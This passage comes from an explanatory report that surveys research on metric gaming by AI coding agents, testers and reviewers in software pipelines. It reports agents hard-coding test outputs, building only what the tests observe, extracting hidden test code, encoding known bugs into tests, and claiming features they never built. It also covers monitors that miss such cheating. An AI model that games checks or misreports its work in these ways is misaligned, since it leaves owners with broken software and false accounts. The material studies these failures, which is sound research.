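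Exploit rates also differ between models outside contest programming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1 across 13 models, on tasks where agents use several tools in sequence. People building a pipeline therefore can't use one model's rate to predict another's.

### Larger programs and missing connections

Contest problems are short, but pipelines increasingly build whole systems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks, ranging from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The held-out tests add no new requirements, because the written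 specification already requires these combinations.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results varied widely. Zhao and colleagues focus on the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and held-out pass rates, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. This percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, from a program that passed every visible test and no held-out ones. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though.

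The most blatant case came from the task of writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept the table because it had the higher visible score, so selection made the result worse.

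Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and left out what the features needed to share. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that a join had brought in. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate reward hacking, yet they call the whole difference between the two pass rates a "reward hacking gap". That name is too broad, because the gap also reflects lack of skill. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap came partly from their inability to build the system.

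One of the paper's experiments helps separate the causes by adding visible tests that combined features while keeping the held-out tests the same. On the database task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do much of the missing work once a test required it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled with conflicting demands in tightly connected code. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. The database result looks like a Goodhart effect, while the other results seem to reflect the difficulty of the tasks more.

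Giving the agents more search steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. An extra step can repair the design or add another patch for one visible test.

Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models have smaller gaps, while Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheat more. Both findings can hold because skill has different effects in the two experiments. A stronger coder is better at building a database that works, which lowers its gap. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no legitimate solution, so skill only helps the coder force a pass. The benchmark also doesn't count a weak model's failed attempt to cheat as cheating.

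### A library that the tests never touched

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gives the clearest example of a coder building only what the tests check. The three Microsoft researchers asked agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework, React, in another, Angular, using the original's working code as the specification. The agents had to deliver a library of parts that other developers could reuse, and the task description ruled out a one-piece demonstration.

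A set of 222 hidden tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. Because a library only runs as part of an application, the tests operated a demo page in a browser. A correct rebuild would pass all 222. The agents could never read the tests' code, but in two of the three conditions they could run the tests and see each one's name and result.

Ma and colleagues tested GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running each model three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they had access and a prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third kept the access but dropped that warning and some other guidance.

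The researchers then checked whether each library contained working code for four features that have to keep track of what the user has done: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They also checked whether the demo used that code. The score doesn't measure either of these. A feature counted as unused if the demo had its own copy of the behaviour, and as missing if the library had no code for it or only code that drew it on the screen.

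| Access to test results | Model | Scores out of 222 | Runs with unused or missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
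| Yes, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Of the 12 runs with access to the tests, 11 used them and scored 221 or 222, while the other never ran them and scored 161. Yet 7 of the 12 left parts of the requested library unused or missing, with 12 parts unused and 8 missing in total. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but its final message still listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had implemented.

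To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for each of the 12 unused parts and reran the relevant tests. No score changed. When they disabled three parts that the demos did use, tests began to fail. The GPT-5.5 and Claude runs had both scored 222, but with the library's resizing code disabled, the GPT-5.5 run still passed all 29 resizing tests, while the Claude run passed only 17.

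This result meets the three conditions for metric gaming better than most. The score rose while the requested library got worse. The agents had the information they needed, because the task description required reusable parts. They also could build such a library, because the same models built real ones when they couldn't run the tests. Access to the test results changed what they built. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote while working that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

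However, the comparison is weaker for unused parts than for missing ones. The runs without access produced no demo for the tests to operate, so the researchers wrote one for each library and connected it to the library's own code. Those runs could therefore hardly have contained an unused part. They could have had missing parts, but the audit found none.

Access to the tests didn't always do harm either. In four Claude runs with access, the table passed every test and the demo used all four parts of the library, a better result than any run without access achieved. But these four runs lacked the packaging file and the agent's own tests, which all three Claude runs without access included.

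Ma and colleagues decline to call the behaviour reward hacking. In their view, reward hacking usually exploits a measure that is wrong or that leaks its answers, whereas their tests were accurate, the test code was hidden, and no prompt made passing the tests the goal. The agents satisfied the tests but neglected what the tests left out. Someone could reply that a library's score is flawed if it ignores whether anything uses the library, and that the agents exploited this flaw. The disagreement is mostly about whether an omission counts as a flaw. It is a Goodhart effect either way, because a score of 222 no longer indicated that the library worked.

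They also don't show whether the agents knew they were satisfying the tests instead of the request. The remark about what the harness can observe suggests that one did. The confident final messages about libraries that didn't exist could instead mean that the agents hadn't noticed.

Results from two models in one product, working on one task, can show that this happens but not how often. The pattern may also depend on the task, since keyboard navigation stayed connected to the library in all but one of the 11 runs that used the tests, and Ma and colleagues can only guess why. Claude neglected parts of the library only without the warning, but the prompts also differed in several other ways, so the warning may not explain the difference.

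### What retrying does to the numbers

Suppose each attempt at the payment bug has a 5% chance of fixing it, a 2% chance of passing the tests without fixing it (a false pass), and a 93% chance of failing the tests. The orchestrator stops at the first pass or when the attempts run out.

If attempts are independent and each has the same 7% chance of passing, the probability of at least one pass within *n* attempts is 1 − 0.93ⁿ. The first pass is real in five sevenths of those cases and false in the other two sevenths.

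| Attempts allowed | Real fix | False pass | No pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 10 | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| 20 | 55% | 22% | 23% |

Retrying makes the coder far more useful and also raises the chance of releasing a false fix from 2% to 22%. Under these assumptions, a pass on the twentieth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first, but the owners receive many more passes overall, for both genuine and false fixes.

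Real bugs differ in difficulty, though, which makes late passes less trustworthy. Suppose that on each attempt the coder has a 10% chance of fixing a bug in one half of the set, no chance of fixing a bug in the other half, and a 2% chance of a false pass on any bug. The averages for a single attempt are still 5% and 2%. After up to twenty attempts per bug, the coder has fixed about 38% of the bugs and falsely passed about 24%, so nearly two in five passes are false. The easy bugs tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to bugs the coder can't fix, where any pass is false.

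Attempts by the same model on the same task are also far from independent. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across their models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones. If ten attempts had each carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, the chance of cheating at least once would have been about 98%. A model that doesn't cheat on a task at first usually doesn't cheat on later attempts either, so the table probably overstates the growth in both columns. Feedback can increase cheating, though, because a coder that has failed honestly several times may become more inclined to try a shortcut.

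### Counting a false pass

Anyone who reports a coder's success rate has to decide how to treat passes that came from cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The last figure is well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Even the lowest has a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

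METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect the rate of cheating.

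METR is also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch more serious problems too. METR could be more worried if misbehavior dropped sharply in later models, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. This is another reason to be cautious about falling rates on any benchmark, including Gabor and colleagues'.

### From one agent to a coder in a team

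Zhong, Gabor, Zhao, Ma and their colleagues all studied one coding agent at a time, as did METR. Some added a search program or a monitor, but none had a planner, tester and reviewer sharing the work. A coder in a team still receives tests and pass-or-fail results, so it can reasonably be expected to take the same kinds of shortcut, though not necessarily at the same rates.

The agents in these experiments could read the whole task. In a team, the coder may receive only the planner's description of one step, so it could write a crude fix because it doesn't know the full request. Its tests may also come from another agent that misunderstood the request, so conflicts like those in *ImpossibleBench* could arise in real pipelines. None of the experiments shows how a coder's shortcut would affect the work of later agents.

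Other agents might catch the shortcut. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models act as monitors and read records of the cheating runs. They detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and justified it as backward compatibility, and the monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation.

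## Testers whose tests detect little

A coder's shortcut succeeds only if it passes the tests, and in many pipelines another agent writes those tests. This tester can do harm without touching anyone else's work, by writing tests that run, pass and look thorough but would also pass if the code were wrong.

The faults a test can detect depend largely on its test oracle, the part that checks whether an output is right. The oracle is usually an assertion, a line that makes the test fail if a stated condition is false. A test without one fails only if the code crashes or never finishes.

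### How a test can pass without checking anything

Suppose the payment coder writes this function, which decides how much to charge when a customer presses Pay:

```python
def amount_to_charge(order_id, total, paid_orders):
    if order_id in paid_orders:
        return 0
    return total
```

An order that the customer has already paid for costs nothing more, and any other order costs its full total. The tester then writes this:

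```python
def test_amount_to_charge():
    amount_to_charge("A17", 40, {"A17"})
    amount_to_charge("A18", 40, {"A17"})
```

The first call is a repeated charge and the second is a new order for the same amount. Together they run every line of the function, but the test doesn't check what either call returns, so it would still pass if the shop charged everyone twice.

A test can also have an assertion that the tester copied from the code's current output. Suppose the coder had used the crude rule instead, refusing any amount that the customer has just paid:

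```python
def should_charge(amount, recent_amounts):
    return amount not in recent_amounts

def test_second_ticket():
    assert should_charge(40, [40]) == False
```

In this test, a customer tries to buy a second $40 concert ticket, and the function should return True. The tester ran the function, saw False, and recorded that as the expected answer. The test will now fail if somebody fixes the bug by making the function accept the second ticket. Programmers sometimes write tests like this on purpose before reorganising old code, because the tests detect later changes, but such tests can't show that the original code was right.

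The third kind of empty test uses a mock, a stand-in for some part of the program. Mocking the payment provider is sensible, because a test shouldn't charge a real card. Mocking the function under test is not:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import shop

@patch("shop.amount_to_charge", return_value=0)
def test_paid_order_costs_nothing(fake):
    assert shop.amount_to_charge("A17", 40, {"A17"}) == 0
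```

The line beginning with @patch replaces the real function with a stand-in that always returns 0, and the assertion then checks the stand-in. Coverage can expose this mistake if no other test runs the real function.

Even exact assertions on real code can detect nothing if the tester picks the wrong case. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that applies rules to incoming mail. It chose messages that the program had already seen, so the correct behaviour was to do nothing. The test checked that the function returned 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that both messages were still there. All three checks also passed when the benchmark replaced the function with a single line returning 0. The reference solution used messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move, so its checks failed on the broken version.

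### Four ways to score a tester

Mutation testing automates what *SWE Atlas* did to the mail function. A program makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each changed version, or mutant. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

The table compares three tests on four mutants of the first payment function. The tests are the original, a version that asserts that the paid order costs 0, and a version that also asserts that the new order costs 40.

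| Change to the code | Effect on the shop | No assertion | One assertion | Two assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" becomes "not in" | Charges paid orders again and gives new ones away | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| The condition is always false | Charges paid orders again | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| "return 0" becomes "return 1" | Charges 1 for a paid order | Survives | Killed | Killed |
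| "return total" becomes "return 0" | Gives every order away | Survives | Survives | Killed |

All three versions have full line coverage, but their mutation scores are 0%, 75% and 100%. A tester scored on coverage has no reason to improve on the first version.

Coverage isn't the only tester metric that can improve without the tests getting any better at finding faults:

| Metric | How a tester can raise it without detecting more real faults |
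|---|---|
| Number of tests | Repeat one test with different order numbers |
| Line coverage | Call every function and ignore the answers |
| Pass rate | Loosen or delete a failing check, or change its expected answer to the actual one |
| Mutation score | Assert whatever the code does now, including its mistakes |

*TDD inside the agent loop*, a small experiment at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, shows that test count and coverage follow mutation score only loosely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly built the same reporting program and tests for it, with instructions to reach at least 80% coverage. Among the versions given mutation scores, coverage was 99% or 100%, while mutation scores ranged from 77% to 90%. One suite of 51 tests scored 90.2%, slightly more than another with 107. Some tests got their expected answer by running the code they were checking, and one passed only if the program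 kept a bug that added employee numbers to a total in dollars. Asking the agent to write its tests before the code didn't reliably prevent these problems.

Pass rate is an even weaker measure of how well tests detect bugs when an agent can run its tests, because it can keep revising them until they all pass. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write tests for 240 open-source projects. For each agent, fewer than 1 in 500 tests failed, yet average mutation scores ranged from 55% to 86%, depending on the agent and project size.

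The mutation score is the hardest of the four to raise with empty tests, but a test without assertions can still kill some mutants, because a mutant that crashes or hangs also counts as killed. A bigger problem is that mutation testing treats the existing code as correct. The test that expects the second concert ticket to be turned away kills the mutant that reverses the crude rule, so it gets full credit. Mutation testing also can only change code that exists. If the coder forgets to connect the charging function to the Pay button, there is no line to mutate.

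A tester can also kill mutants that other tests already kill. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured the tests that agents added while working on 271 real bug reports. These tests killed many mutants, but at most 9.3% of the mutants in any group had survived both the existing tests and the benchmark's held-out tests.

### Assertions and mocks in public code

Researchers studying what agents write in ordinary projects have mostly used GitHub, where many agents sign their changes. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 test patches from 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes). Each patch combined all of one pull request's changes to one test file. Five agents wrote the patches between December 2024 and July 2025.

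A program searched the added lines for assertions and sorted the patches into eight categories. Patches counted as strong if they compared a value, checked for a particular error, content or type, or combined such checks. They counted as weak if they had no assertion, or only checked that something existed, that a condition was true, that a mock was called, or that the output matched a stored snapshot. By this measure, 80.2% of the patches were weak.

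That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they are. If an agent changes one import in a file full of good assertions, the patch contains no assertion and counts as weak. New files avoid this problem because the patch is the whole file. Among new files, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure reflects Codex more than the other four agents. Banik and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results can't show that agents write worse tests than people do.

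Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 across 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

Much of that gap could come from agents working in projects that need more mocks. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with others within the same repositories. Where agents made few commits, the typical rates were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference they call negligible. Where agents were more active, the rates were 36% and 28%, which they class as a small effect. They detected mocks by looking for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". This method can't distinguish a mock of the payment provider, which is good practice, from a mock of the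 function under test. The results therefore show that agents mock somewhat more often, but not that their tests detect less.

*Beyond Test Presence* reports better results for agents. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) collected 179,732 files from agents and 24,941 from people, and classified the assertions in the Python tests. They classed 85.4% of the agents' assertions as strong, against 88.1% of people's. The agents also tried more kinds of awkward input, such as zeros and empty lists, scoring 0.62 on a measure of variety, against 0.32 for people. But they used more features that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next, such as random numbers and file access, with 0.41 per file against 0.30 for people.

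These comparisons have a serious flaw. Jhanglani and colleagues used a program that recognised named assertion methods but not the plain "assert" statements common in modern Python, including those in the examples above. It found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of an equally large sample of agent files, and they say this invalidates a direct comparison of assertion strength. Their finding that neither group ever tests negative numbers is almost certainly wrong too, because Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, and the program looked for −1 as a single value.

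Banik and colleagues found mostly weak patches, while Jhanglani and colleagues found mostly strong assertions, although both teams drew on the same public dataset of agents' pull requests. Their results differ because the first team counted patches and the second counted assertions. Suppose an agent changes ten test files, putting two exact comparisons in each of two files and no assertions in the other eight. Banik and colleagues would count 80% of its patches as weak, while Jhanglani and colleagues would count 100% of its assertions as strong, because files without assertions don't affect their percentage.

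In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found that agent-written tests in TypeScript projects had a median of two assertions, compared with one for human-written tests, and that both kinds of test raised coverage by similar amounts. They recommend mutation testing as the next step, since more assertions don't necessarily find more faults.

### Tests against deliberate faults

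Two large studies compared tests written by agents with tests written by people, and in both the agents did at least as well overall. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, studied the tests in Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built for him over several weeks. Claude usually wrote these tests without being asked. Leith compared them with human-written tests from Django and Pandas, two large, well-maintained Python projects.

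For each test, he first undid the code change that came with it and checked whether the test failed, as it should. 96.6% of the Extractor tests failed, as did 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of Pandas's. This check is weak when the change introduced a new function, because undoing the change removes the function, and any test that calls it will fail, even one with no assertion.

Mutants were harder to detect. When Leith mutated the lines that each change had touched, single tests detected 53.2% of the mutants in Extractor, 48.0% in Django and 45.0% in Pandas. When he mutated any relevant line that a test ran, the rates were 46.3% in Extractor, 50.0% in Django and 45.7% in Pandas. On this second measure, his analysis rules out, at 95% confidence, that Claude's tests were more than 5.9 percentage points worse than Django's.

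Leith warns that nobody knows what kill rate is good enough. He cites Papadakis and colleagues, who found only a weak link between mutation scores and the detection of real faults among test suites of the same size. His scores are therefore better for ranking tests than for judging how safe a program is.

Leith also had AI agents grade each test's design, and he checked the most serious complaints by hand. Six of 298 Extractor tests had critical defects, compared with five of 342 in Django and one of 344 in Pandas. One Extractor test was meant to show that a search returned an exact match over a partial one, but its data held only one item, so the exact and partial searches both found it. When Leith disabled the exact search, the test still passed.

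Pasternak and colleagues gave their agents the narrower job of writing new tests for Python, C++ and Rust projects after removing the human-written ones. They inserted up to 120 small faults in each project. They also measured vacuous tests, which still pass when every function body is replaced with a stub that does nothing useful.

| Measure | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Cursor (Grok 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Human tests |
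|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score, all projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Mutation score, small projects | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| Mutation score, large projects | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Vacuous tests, all projects | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Tests per small project | 152 | 124 | 32 | 37 |

All three agents beat the human suites overall, but Codex fell slightly behind on the large projects, which had 5,000 to 10,000 lines. Claude Code and Cursor also relied heavily on writing many tests. In Python, each human test killed 1.41 mutants on average, compared with 1.11 for Codex, 0.39 for Cursor and 0.23 for Claude Code. A metric that counted tests would favour Claude Code over Codex by far more than the difference in the faults they detect.

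### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they looked at different generations of models. Banik and colleagues' patches date from July 2025 or earlier, and Hora and Robbes's commits from 2025. Leith's main results come from models released in February 2026 or later, and Pasternak and colleagues used even newer ones. Leith also compared generations within one project, the container registry Quay, where 24 of 233 tests (10.3%) by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical defects, against 8 of 214 (3.7%) by later models. The maintainers may also have changed their instructions or their review between the two periods, so the newer models may not account for the whole drop.

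Oracle strength also varies with the task. Banik and colleagues found strong oracles in 18.2% of patches from feature work, 24.9% of those from testing tasks and 25.6% of those from bug fixes. An agent adding a feature may treat the tests as secondary. Testing was the only task for Pasternak and colleagues' agents, which could read the code and run their tests against it.

Agents do much worse when they work from a written specification. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), test suites by OpenAI's Sol killed only 25.5% of mutants. When the researchers replaced their specifications with other documentation, Sol wrote 40% fewer tests and the share of mutants killed fell to 4.0%. Suites often tested the main function but not combinations of inputs. For example, Sol tested one program with a single input file, while Claude Opus used two and caught a mutant that appeared only with both. A tester in a pipeline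 may face similar conditions if the planner gives it a description but no working code.

The prompts also differ. Pasternak and colleagues told their agents that every assertion should fail if the behaviour it described changed, and forbade tests that assert nothing. Nobody knows what most of the agents on GitHub were told. The GitHub patches show what older agents delivered in the course of other work, while the mutation scores show what newer agents can do when asked for good tests.

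### Gaming or imitation

A weak test may be an attempt to satisfy a metric, or it may resemble the human tests that the model learned from. About one in ten of the human tests in Pasternak and colleagues' projects was vacuous, a rate similar to the agents'. One of the defective Django tests included a check for a warning, but the check could never run because the error that the test expected always came first.

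A high rate of missing assertions could mean that agents are gaming a metric or only imitating the weak tests people write. Changing or removing the metric could distinguish the two, because the agents' tests should change in response only if they are gaming it.

In 55.7% of the 675 Codex runs that Pasternak and colleagues recorded, Codex made no attempt to measure coverage, so it can hardly have been trying to raise the coverage figure. But the requirement that tests pass did change some of them. In 75 runs (11.1%), Codex kept an assertion that accepted wrong behaviour or no longer checked what it was meant to.

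In one case, Codex noticed that a geometry library returned twice the correct area for a circle. It then wrote a test requiring an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, when the right answer is 4π, and finished with 104 passing tests. In another case, it first wrote a test requiring a particular error when river data were missing. The code failed with an unrelated arithmetic error, so Codex changed the test to require the arithmetic error.

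These cases look more like gaming than imitation, because Codex had the right area and had already written the stricter error check. But its instructions were to test the code as it was, leave the source alone and stop once all the tests passed, so recording the wrong area could have been an overly literal way to obey. A better option was to mark the correct check as an expected failure, which its Python test framework allows. This would have recorded the bug without making the suite fail.

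Clearer instructions helped only a little. In a new prompt, Pasternak and colleagues told Codex to work out expected answers independently, not to change them merely to match the output, and to measure coverage and fill the gaps. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, and vacuous tests fell from 3.9% to 3.6%. Each project had one run with the new prompt, against an average of three with the old one, so a difference this small could partly be luck.

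None of these field studies varied the metric, which would be the most direct way to tell gaming from imitation. A researcher could have one model write tests for the same code several times, telling it in different runs that the tests will be judged by count, coverage or mutation score, or not judged, and then measure how many withheld faults each suite detects. If the model were gaming coverage, its suites from the coverage runs would have higher coverage but detect fewer faults than those from the unscored runs. If all the suites detected about the same number of faults, imitation or lack of skill would be more likely. The researcher would also need to run a version of the model from before any training that rewarded its tests, to rule out habits learned in that training.

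## Reviewers that approve or reject too much

Weak tests leave more faults for the reviewer, the payment team's other gate, to catch. A reviewer can make a false approval, which lets a faulty change through, or a false rejection, which sends back a sound one. A reviewer that can't perfectly tell good work from bad can usually reduce one error by making more of the other, and its metric can influence which error it makes more often.

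Suppose 100 changes reach the reviewer and 20 of them are faulty. The table compares a lenient reviewer with a strict one.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes caught, out of 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Sound changes rejected, out of 80 | 2 | 32 |
| Changes approved, faulty or sound | 90 | 49 |
| Correct verdicts | 86 | 67 |

A team that counts approved changes, perhaps to keep work moving, will prefer the lenient reviewer (90 approvals to 49), while a team that counts caught faults will prefer the strict one (19 caught to 8). A reviewer can get a perfect score without reading any code, by approving everything if the team counts approvals or rejecting everything if it counts caught faults.

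The owners' preference depends on how much harm each error does. Replacing the lenient reviewer with the strict one prevents 11 faulty releases and adds 30 wrongful rejections. The change is worthwhile only if a released fault does more than 30/11, or about 2.7, times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. A bug that charges customers twice probably does that much harm, but a misaligned button may not.

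Scores that look neutral also assign a weight to each kind of error. The share of correct verdicts weights both errors equally, so the lenient reviewer scores higher. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty changes caught and the share of sound changes approved. On this measure the strict reviewer scores higher, by 77.5% to 68.75%. Because there are four sound changes for every faulty one here, balanced accuracy counts a missed fault as much as four wrongful rejections.

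The break-even point also depends on how often the coder submits faulty changes, so upgrading the coder can make an unchanged reviewer too strict. If a better coder submits only 5 faulty changes in 100 and both reviewers keep the same error rates, a released fault has to be about 13 times as bad as a wrongful rejection before the strict reviewer is the better choice.

### How often AI reviewers make each error

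In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django. All had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for fairness. The researchers used stronger tests and a later check of the labels to class 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

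| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches approved | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

Even the best setting approved 45% of the wrong patches, so none of these reviewers would block wrong patches reliably. They still help a little. If one patch in six is wrong, 83.3% of all patches are correct, compared with 91.2% of the patches that Opus approves at high effort.

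Opus caught more wrong patches at higher effort without rejecting more correct ones, so the extra effort made it better at telling the two apart rather than stricter. At low effort, Opus gave 18 verdicts without any recorded thinking. All 18 were approvals, including six of wrong patches.

A reviewer can also identify a defect and approve the patch anyway. Haiku at high effort approved 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The prompt limited rejections to unmet requirements and functional defects that mattered, so Haiku may have treated these defects as too minor to justify rejection.

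Some of the false approvals may be correct, because a Claude model that checked the labels judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. Shen and Zhang also work for Trust My Bot, which makes an agent system with an AI review gate, although such poor results do little to promote AI review.

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a few cases where a model seemed to reject correct code, but the code was wrong and had passed the benchmark's tests anyway.

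Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that reviewers erred mostly towards rejection. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and broken versions of short functions and asked whether each one met its description. The models couldn't run the code. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, GPT-4o approved 19 broken functions and rejected 184 correct ones when asked for only a yes or no. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any problem, the false approvals almost disappeared, but the false rejections rose to 451, or 88% of the correct functions.

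The longer prompt therefore added 267 false rejections while preventing at most 19 false approvals. That is worthwhile only if a missed bug does at least 14 times as much harm as a false rejection. Half of these functions were broken, and the figure would be higher in a pipeline with fewer faults.

Across all five models, 48% of the explanations for false rejections claimed a logic error, often without giving an example that could prove it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Asking for explanations didn't make every model stricter. On another set of problems, it led Mistral Small to approve more broken functions and reject fewer correct ones.

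The two studies disagree partly because their reviewers saw different faults. Jin and Chen used known bugs in short functions. The wrong patches in the Django study had already passed a test suite, which removes the more obvious mistakes. A reviewer that works after a tester also sees code that has passed tests, so its false approval rate will probably be higher than on untested code. The Django reviewers could also run a test to check a suspicion, and their prompt discouraged minor objections. None of the patches was written to fool a reviewer, whereas a coder gaming its metric might try to do so.

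A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences. In the example at the start of this section, a reviewer that approved everything would be right 80% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly classified 68.5% of 492 AI-written pieces of code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. Someone choosing a reviewer would also need to know how many of the errors were approvals of incorrect code.

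### Counting the cost of a rejection

Outside coding, *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a verifier on simulated customer-service jobs such as returns and exchanges. The verifier read the end of each conversation but had no access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 invalid results and 16 of 92 correct ones. With this mix of invalid and correct results, and ignoring the small cost of running it, the verifier is worth having unless rejecting a correct result does more than about five times (83/16) as much harm as accepting an invalid one.

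Zhang and colleagues publish their own break-even formula for the cost of an accepted error:

L* = (ΔC − V·ΔP) / ΔF

Here ΔC is the extra running cost of a set-up, V is the value of a correct result, ΔP is the rise in the share of correct results, and ΔF is the fall in the share of accepted errors. The set-up is worth using if an accepted error costs at least L*. The formula leaves out the cost of false rejections. It counts a correct result as a success even if the verifier withholds it, so a verifier that rejected everything would look excellent if errors were expensive.

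Catching an error doesn't always prevent its effects, either. The verifier ran after the agent had finished, so a mistaken refund or cancellation could remain in place even if the verifier rejected the result. The payment reviewer has an advantage because it sees the code before any customer uses it.

### Failed checks in multi-agent systems

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for failures in 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems and sorted them into 14 kinds. Incorrect verification, where a checker passes wrong output, accounted for 9.1% of the failures. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2%, and stopping too early for 6.2%. (*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same three percentages for its own agents, but an exact match is more likely to be a reprint than a second measurement.)

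These figures come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and a language model did most of the labelling. They also can't show that false approvals are more common than false rejections, because none of the 14 kinds of failure covers a checker rejecting good work. Some false rejections may have been counted as repeated steps, which made up 15.7% of the failures.

### Verifiers that keep rejecting good answers

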